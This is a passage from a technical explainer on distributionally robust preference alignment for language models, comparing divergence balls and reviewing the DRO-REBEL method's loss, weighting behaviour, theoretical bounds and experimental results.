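| Chi-squared ball | 0.62 | 1.00 |
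| KL ball | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein-1 ball | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The divergence balls affect the model only when judgements disagree, because reweighting identical judgements changes nothing. The Wasserstein ball makes the model less certain whether or not the judgements disagree. If the chi-squared radius is at least 0.28, the adversary can give the 20% minority half the weight, and the model then scores the two responses equally.

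That compromise may be reasonable if the minority has a different but legitimate preference, but if the 20% are mistakes, the model has discarded useful information. When the groups ask different kinds of questions, the model can learn separate answers for each, so giving the minority's questions extra weight does not require a compromise.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply DRO to a different training method called REBEL. In each round, REBEL draws two responses from the current model and obtains reward scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ for them. It then fits the difference in scores with the loss

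$$\Big(\tfrac1s(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)-(r_1-r_2)\Big)^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of response $i$ and $s$ is a step size. If one response scores higher, the update raises its log-probability relative to the other.

DRO-REBEL has three versions. The Wasserstein version penalises the gradient of the loss, the KL version reweights the comparisons, and the chi-squared version finds the weights by solving a one-dimensional dual problem. Reweighting can be much more aggressive in DRO-REBEL than in DPO because the loss is squared. With a KL penalty of $\lambda=1$, a comparison with an error of 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with an error of 1. In DPO, moving from $\beta h=-1$ to $\beta h=-2$ multiplies the weight by only about 2.3. Inaccurate reward scores could therefore strongly influence the KL version.

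For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, earlier theory for robust DPO bounded the squared parameter error by order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Sahu and Wells prove a bound of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, for DRO-REBEL. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, these orders are 0.1 and 0.01. But the same argument gives order $d/n$ for the KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO, so the improved rate is no reason to prefer REBEL. REBEL's theoretical advantage is its smaller constants, because the squared loss avoids factors that grow exponentially in the logistic case. All these results assume that both the rewards and the model's log-probabilities (up to normalisation) are linear in fixed features, which is a strong simplification for a large language model.

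Robust DPO had already improved performance when the mix of user preferences changed. Sahu and Wells tested DRO-REBEL on two tasks from the robust DPO paper, a controlled task about the emotions expressed in text and a larger task that combines several reward objectives. They added a test on a data set about helpful and harmless answers that the model had not trained on. DRO-REBEL did better than earlier robust and non-robust methods on all three, including on preference mixtures absent from training.

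DRO-REBEL differs from robust DPO in its loss, its use of reward scores and its use of fresh responses during training. Any of these could explain part of its gains, so the gains do not show which ball is best for preference data. Comparing the three DRO-REBEL versions with ordinary REBEL, on the same preference mixtures and with equal tuning, would give a clearer answer.
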